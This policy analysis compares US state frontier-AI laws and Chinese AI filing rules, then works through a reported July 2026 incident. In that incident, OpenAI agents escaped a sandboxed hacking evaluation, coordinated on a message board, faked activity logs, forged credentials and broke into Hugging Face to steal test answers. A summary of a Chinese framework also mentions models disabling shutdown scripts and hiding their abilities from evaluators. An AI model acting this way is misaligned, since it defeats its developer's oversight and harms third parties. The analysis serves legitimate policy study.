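Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

A large developer's report must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and summarise anything else the developer did to follow its framework. The training-data laws don't require this information. A reader of the report on the weapons chatbot should learn whether the company had tested it for help with weapons and what the company found. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can check a model's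 claimed results more easily.

Companies can meet the duty with a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. They may redact it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't check whether a redaction protects dangerous information or hides an embarrassing test result.

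A developer can also publish the report at the moment of release, which gives officials no time to read it first. None of the three laws requires their approval before release. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous.

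### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws address models that a company uses only internally much more clearly than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover them. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

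Developers normally submit the summaries every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

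Under this duty, a government could learn of a dangerous model months before the public does. But a company only has to summarise "any" assessments it makes, and the laws don't specify how often it must test an internal model or for what. The framework has to explain how the company assesses internal use, so a company that made no assessments would have trouble complying, but a few shallow assessments might be enough.

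### What counts as a critical safety incident

The reporting duty depends on two definitions, which all three states word almost identically. The first, catastrophic risk, has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model. That is reasonable for a fact in a chemistry textbook, but a company might also invoke the exclusion for the weapons chatbot by arguing that every fact in its coaching was already in print. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from harm that a model and other software cause together if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

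The second definition is critical safety incident, which means any of these four events:

1. Someone gains access to the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, modifies them or takes them out of the company's possession, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
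4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of the list describes disasters that have already happened. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's best model, the first item would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft had led to an injury. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to report such a theft whether or not anyone is hurt, and SB 1047 would often have required this too. On the most natural reading of the second item, if a model carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million, the developer would not have to report it unless the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

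Only the fourth item clearly covers a near miss, and it has several conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or breaking into a stranger's network isn't enough. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during an evaluation is exempt only if the evaluation was designed to elicit this behaviour, so a test of some other skill, such as hacking, would not obviously qualify for the exemption. Finally, the episode must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, makes that judgement first.

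California's whistleblower chapter contains a slightly broader version of the same list. It includes theft of weights that leads to property damage, and the model need not exceed the compute threshold. This version helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not expand the company's duty to report.

#### Fifteen days, 72 hours and 24 hours

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois gives it 72 hours from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, starting either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The starting point may matter as much as the number of days, because a company in California could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. The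 "reasonable belief" wording in Illinois and New York largely rules out that argument.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a company that realised a stolen model was about to hurt someone might not yet have to report it.

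The first report can be short. California's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the states need only review developers' reports. The reports are confidential, and the public will see anonymised annual summaries. California must begin producing these summaries on 1 January 2027, New York a year later and Illinois by the start of 2029.

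California and New York may also let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if that substitute also requires independent audits.

### Employees who see a danger

A reporting duty works badly if only the company knows an incident has happened. California and Illinois therefore protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

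Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with anyone accused in it.

California makes retaliation fairly risky for the company. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A successful employee can recover legal fees, and a court can act quickly to stop retaliation while the case continues. The weakness of these protections is their narrow coverage. An engineer on a product team who notices that a model is disabling its own monitoring may not be "responsible for" that risk, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower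 law.

New York's law has no such protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts contained them but the final act does not. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists employee protections among the provisions that remained after the March amendments, but the amended text contains none.

### Illinois's audits and California's verifiers

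The Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises or take no copies.

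The Illinois auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework's thresholds are adequate, so the maker of the weapons chatbot could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates the requirement when it calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models".

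Even so, this is the only one of the three laws that requires someone outside the company to routinely compare the published framework with the company's records. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, so they may know less than the auditor.

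California has taken a voluntary route to outside assessment, through two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says that these organisations will have to show that they are independent of the companies they assess (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. An earlier version of that bill, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), also banned auditors from disclosing confidential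 information without authorisation and made the state agency responsible for handling misconduct reports.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier version would have given a developer with a certified model a legal presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury or property damage. To rebut it, the victim would have needed evidence that the developer had been careless. This would have given companies a good reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature removed the presumption, along with a proposed state commission on AI standards. The bill still provides a way to identify competent assessors, but developers don't have to use them. The two acts may matter most for Illinois, whose audit rule will create a sudden demand for qualified auditors.

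### What disappeared after SB 1047

SB 53 contains none of SB 1047's duties on shutdown capability, computing clusters and annual audits. CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. A developer may still commit to a shutdown procedure in its framework, and would then have to follow it.

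A state that places no duties on computing providers depends on developers to identify themselves. California requires no one else to report that a company has bought enough computing capacity for a frontier training run. New York and Illinois will at least publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so someone might notice if a developer is missing.

According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, and Illinois then enacted one. A Michigan bill would also require outside audits, but it was far from passage in June.

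The largest omission from SB 53 is SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mentions care only in its opening findings, in an unenforceable observation that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A large developer in California may lawfully release a very dangerous model if its framework permits the release and its public statements are accurate.

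### Disclosure now, stricter rules later

Supporters of this approach argue that legislators don't yet know which rules would work, not that publishing documents makes a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks and safeguards, which legislators can then use to write better rules. One contributor to the report has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

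AEI reaches a similar conclusion from the conservative side, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that wrote exact test procedures in 2023 would have written them for chatbots, and they might not have been useful for agents that can work for days on their own. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. New York's office can add some reporting and publication requirements itself.

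How well this works will depend on what evidence becomes available. The frameworks and release reports should let researchers compare how companies test for the same danger. Incident reports are less promising because the definition of an incident leaves out most near misses, so few reports will be filed. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from planes that almost collided, but a state that hears about AI incidents mainly after someone has died will learn more slowly and after more harm has been done. The Carnegie report lists better information about serious incidents, stronger evaluation of models and a response to AI that automates AI research among the things California still needs.

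California's current law falls short of the state's intention to "trust but verify." SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but doesn't provide for an outside audit. Illinois will come closer to that goal in 2028.

Critics object that these laws only require what the leading companies were already doing. The California and New York legislatures largely agree, declaring in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Leading companies had promised such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, and Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating the state bills. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed and that those that "mirror industrial practice" had passed.

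The objection is right about the frameworks, but it understates the effect of making commitments legally binding. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment risks only bad publicity. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and justify the change, and it can be sued if it breaks the commitment or misleads the public about it. The law also covers large competitors that never made voluntary commitments. The statutes go beyond Anthropic's proposal in at least one respect, because they require frameworks to cover the security of model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from the company's version.

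The objection is stronger against the claim that these laws constrain the leading developers today. A company that already wrote a framework, tested its models and published the results has had to change fairly little. The laws make it harder for that company to be less careful than it promised, but they don't require any more care than that, even if its original promises were too weak for the models it now builds.

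## What Chinese rules require before and after release

A company normally has to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore delay a product's launch, a power that none of the American frontier laws gives regulators. But the assessment behind the filing deals mostly with political and other unlawful content, and barely covers whether the chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

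### One rule for each technology

China has no general AI law. In July 2026 the state planning agency spoke of speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). Scholars have also published drafts. Regulators have issued separate rules for each new technology, based on older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou [解, 任 and 周], 2026), a law firm's overview of these rules, starts with recommendation algorithms.

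The recommendation rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover services that choose what a user sees, such as news feeds, search engines and online shops. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and a shop may not use what it knows about customers to charge them unreasonably different prices. A company whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must also file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment. The phrase, which later rules reuse, roughly means that the service could influence or organise large numbers of people. The company can file up to ten working days after launch, so officials may learn about the algorithm only once people are using it.

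The deep-synthesis provisions followed on 10 January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters text, voices, music, images or virtual people. They extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to such services, so a developer can have duties even if another company runs the app.

The Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023. They make providers responsible for what their services produce and require them to use lawful sources of training data and uphold "core socialist values". A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. The measures also require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion. They don't plainly require a company to get permission before launch. The CAC created that requirement in practice by running a separate, stricter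 filing process for generative AI.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), reports that it raises fines, covers more conduct abroad and adds an Article 20 on AI. That article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the law, describes the additions mainly as language about state support. The additions place no new binding duties on AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, although regulators could cite the article as a basis for later rules.

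IAPP notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on ethics, autonomous agents and human-like chatbots. Regulators turned to all three in 2026. In March several ministries issued measures on ethics review. In April the CAC and four other departments issued rules for chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The chatbot rules took effect on 15 July and make providers liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

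A companion service must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial regulator before launch. It must do so again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The second assessment is useful because problems that testers miss often appear once many people use a product. But it depends on the number of users, so a companion app could become far more capable without a new assessment under this provision.

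### From application to filing number

The company first works out which procedure applies. If its app only calls a model that has already completed the national filing, the company registers with the local internet regulator. If the company offers its own model to the public and the service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot usually could, it needs the national filing.

For the national filing, the company assesses the safety of its training data, model and service, using its own staff or an outside assessor. It then applies to the provincial office of the CAC. Besides the assessment report, the application typically includes the user agreement, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials review the application and may question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application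 to the national office, which reviews it again and publishes the service's name with a filing number. The service must then display the model's name and filing number to its users.

The 2022 provisions give officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing. The generative AI filing appears to have no comparable published deadline, so it is hard to say exactly how long it takes, but companies commonly allow several months. That is a long wait for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

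According to the CAC's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). This means 497 services completed the national filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The system can evidently handle many applications, but its strictness is less clear because the notices list only the services that passed, not those that officials rejected or that gave up.

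### What a model has to pass

The main benchmark for the assessment is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction links it to the filing procedure, so applicants have good reason to follow it. The AI providers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it.

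The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company writes test questions on all 31 risks, tests the model on samples of them, and scores its answers.

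| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type of data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, for both a human check and a software check | 90 percent free of all the risks |
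| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The test of answers applies to the model's direct output, so a company can't pass with a bad model by using a filter to delete forbidden words afterwards. The company must also update its questions at least once a month.

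The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack capability or loss of control. A question about nerve agents might fit under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", and a careful company could include several. But even these questions would offer weak protection because of how the test is scored. The standard requires at least 50 test questions on the promotion of terrorism. If a bank of 2,000 questions included only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25 could still pass with 97.5 percent if all its other answers were acceptable.

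The refusal test has the same problem. With 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would refuse 96 percent of the sample, just above the pass mark. An overall percentage makes sense for insults or factual errors, where one more bad answer does limited harm, but little sense for weapons, where a single accurate answer could be enough to cause catastrophic harm.

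The tests also record what a model answers rather than what it can do. A chatbot that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon would pass if it usually refused the questions in the bank, even though users might find a phrasing that got past the refusals. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the standard doesn't provide for testing a version with fewer safeguards. It also doesn't test whether a model can break into a computer network or tries to deceive its testers.

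Some of the standard's other requirements would help against serious dangers. A company must check its model for hidden backdoors, monitor users' inputs for attacks, prepare emergency measures and repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. It must also keep its training environment separate from the one that serves the public. The standard requires this separation to prevent data leaks and improper access, so the separation would not necessarily contain an agent trying to escape.

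TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, addressed catastrophic risks more explicitly in an earlier document. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard built on that document and is now the benchmark for filing, but it has no such clause. Perhaps the drafters left it out because nobody could test whether a company had been "cautious", though they could have replaced it with a test.

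Officials may ask a model questions that appear in no published standard, so they could be testing for weapons knowledge privately, but one official's remarks cast doubt on whether they do so systematically. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The broadcaster CNR (央广网) carried his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If regulators still lack routine tests of safeguards, they are unlikely to have a thorough programme to measure what a model can do without safeguards.

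### Catastrophic risk in voluntary documents

Ng's *AI Policy in China* explains that Chinese policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Almost all of the provisions on catastrophic risk are voluntary. The main official text is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every September since 2024.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version discussed open-source models and catastrophic risks in much more depth than the first. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework recognises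 the misuse of AI to build weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

TC260 published the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or manage. A box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test and entered real outside systems to get a better score. The last example closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, though the box names no company. The framework also calls for work on common guidelines for catastrophic risks, which suggests that China doesn't yet have them.

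The framework is guidance, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in an interview that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The news site Huaqiao Wang reprinted the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (华侨网, 2026). Used that way, the framework would be a little like the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act's binding duties back the EU code. A Chinese official who thought a company had neglected loss of control would have no comparable duty to cite.

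The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western company's safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which was developed outside the government's rule-making. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each one, developers are supposed to set a "red line" that a model must not cross and a "yellow line" as an early warning, then test the model against both. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards. Developers should not release a model past the red line and may have to stop work on it.

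Shanghai AI Laboratory tried the method on a range of Chinese and foreign models that summer. It found none past a red line, but most were past the yellow line for persuasion, and it couldn't rule out that models had also passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. More recently, in August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. No Chinese law attaches a consequence to such a result, so the developer doesn't have to report it or delay a release.

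Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, promising to test their models, maintain risk-management teams and support research on frontier safety. Zhipu AI had earlier signed the international commitments made in Seoul. California has turned such promises into law, but in China neither the commitments nor any version of TC260's framework had become binding by early December 2026.

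Official interest in these dangers has been uneven. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, has a safety benchmark with topics such as "Appeal for power", but ChinAI pointed out that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the invention of false facts. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

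The tone changed in 2026, when President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development and chose the quotations to show that China would cooperate, so its selection probably favours that view. Still, Framework 3.0 repeats much of Xi's list, and by September Concordia AI was reporting that the regulator had also flagged loss of control and biological risk.

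### Research, internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities and let its own engineers use it for months before having to file. A company that served only customers abroad would not have to file either. The December 2025 draft of the companion rules was limited in the same way, as Geopolitechs explained in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The ethics-review measures of March 2026 may cover more research, because they apply to organisations engaged in AI activities, not only to public services.

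These exemptions are understandable in rules about information, because an unreleased model can't expose millions of people to rumours or insults to national heroes. But the model can still escape from a test environment or be stolen.

The filing system also fits open-weight models poorly. A company that runs a public chatbot in China on someone else's open model needs a filing or a registration, but the Interim Measures don't clearly treat publishing the weights as providing a service. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so it's unclear whether the country's strictest control covers the form of release its developers are best known for. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also lists prohibited uses of downloaded models, but these "red lines" are guidance, like the rest of the document.

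China's commerce ministry proposed binding export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that the June letter to Anthropic restricted.

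The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Until the ministry adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials could at least learn from registration which advanced models are about to leave the country, but they would not learn whether a model was dangerous unless they also asked for test results. Export rules also do not address misuse inside China.

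### A capable regulator with a narrow test

On an optimistic view, China has already built the most difficult part of this system. The CAC has handled well over a thousand national filings, and companies are used to giving it their test questions and waiting for an answer. It can also act after release. In the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. Regulators have reused parts of each rule in the next, and the 2022 algorithm filing became a model for generative AI. They might be able to add a test for weapons knowledge just by revising a standard, which is usually quicker than passing a new law. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that TC260's framework may preview future standards and regulations.

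Sceptics think the system mainly controls information, as its designers intended. Its staff can recognise a forbidden answer about Chinese history, but that skill doesn't help them judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work. The record since 2023 gives the sceptics some support. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that after the Interim Measures, the CAC worked through yearly frameworks rather than rushing to issue binding rules. In 2026 it did issue a major binding rule, on emotional dependence on chatbots.

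The optimists are right about how much power the regulator has, and the sceptics are right about how it uses that power today. Some of the gap between the regulator's power and its use would be fairly easy to close. The drafters of the standard could add separate questions on weapons and cyberattacks and require a much higher score on those than on everything else. The CAC could also ask people in China who know how to measure dangerous abilities, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, to examine the strongest models before it issues a filing number. Extending the filing to internal models and published weights would be harder, because it would end exemptions that Chinese developers rely on as they compete with American developers.

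## A worked test: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

China's filing rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and such a model led the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The American and European rules cover more of a developer's internal operations, so the break-in is a fair test of them.

### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and had put the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents (copies of a model that pursue a task by themselves) got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 July, looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

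Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, connected its own models to the attack the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

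OpenAI (2026) later added that the more capable of the models was a research prototype it had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

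### California's definition, element by element

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July, but a similar event would raise the same questions in New York and Illinois from 2027.

SB 53's reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, whether or not they are on sale, and the state's form includes a question about internal use. It is less certain that the prototype was a frontier model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for its training compute, so outsiders can't confirm that it exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

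Even if it did, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nothing like that happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the elements of this fourth kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubted that the break-in met all of them.

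#### Deception against the developer

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may amount to deception. But a security control can be defeated without deceiving anyone, and the agents may simply have tried everything available. In July the public didn't know whether they had hidden what they were doing.

Later evidence makes this element easier to meet. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's timeline also records forged administrator credentials. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything other than deception, though OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to deceive only an automated system, not the company.

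#### Outside a test designed to elicit it

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task and hadn't contemplated an attack on a real company.

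The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED's reading has some basis, since a model taking a hacking test is meant to defeat security measures. But the measures in the test protected a practice target, and the agents also defeated those protecting OpenAI and Hugging Face.

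According to OpenAI's timeline, some of the conduct began in a training run rather than an evaluation, when an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. The exclusion wouldn't cover deception during training, but a prosecutor or regulator would still have to show that the training episode met the other elements.

#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena consider this element the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities add something to the risk of a disaster, but the break-in caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

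One can reasonably argue that the incident did demonstrate a material increase in risk. That element concerns what an episode reveals about future risk, since otherwise the fourth category would add little to the other three. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August, which would make it awkward for the company to argue in court that the risk had not materially increased. It could still point out that the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase, and that stealing test answers is very different from shutting down a hospital.

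On the evidence available by the end of August, a report was arguably due, but a developer that declined to file one would have had a reasonable defence.

### What California concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, neither said which part of the threshold the hack failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings. His view matters because his office receives the reports, but a court wouldn't have to follow it.

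OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation continued, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the law's high damage threshold left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack.

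If SB 53 did apply, the 15-day deadline would run from when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. A discovery date of 20 July would put the deadline at 4 August, well after OpenAI went public. Counting from the June alarm would put it at 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The alarm alone probably wasn't a discovery in the legal sense, because the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face and the staff who saw it didn't grasp its significance. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore slightly rewards a company for being slow to understand its own warnings.

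The state would also have learned very little from a report, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than the state's short form requires.

SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published safety frameworks may fit these facts better. Those frameworks must address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If OpenAI's response to the warnings in May and June broke a commitment in its framework, the attorney general could sue without proving that a critical safety incident had occurred.

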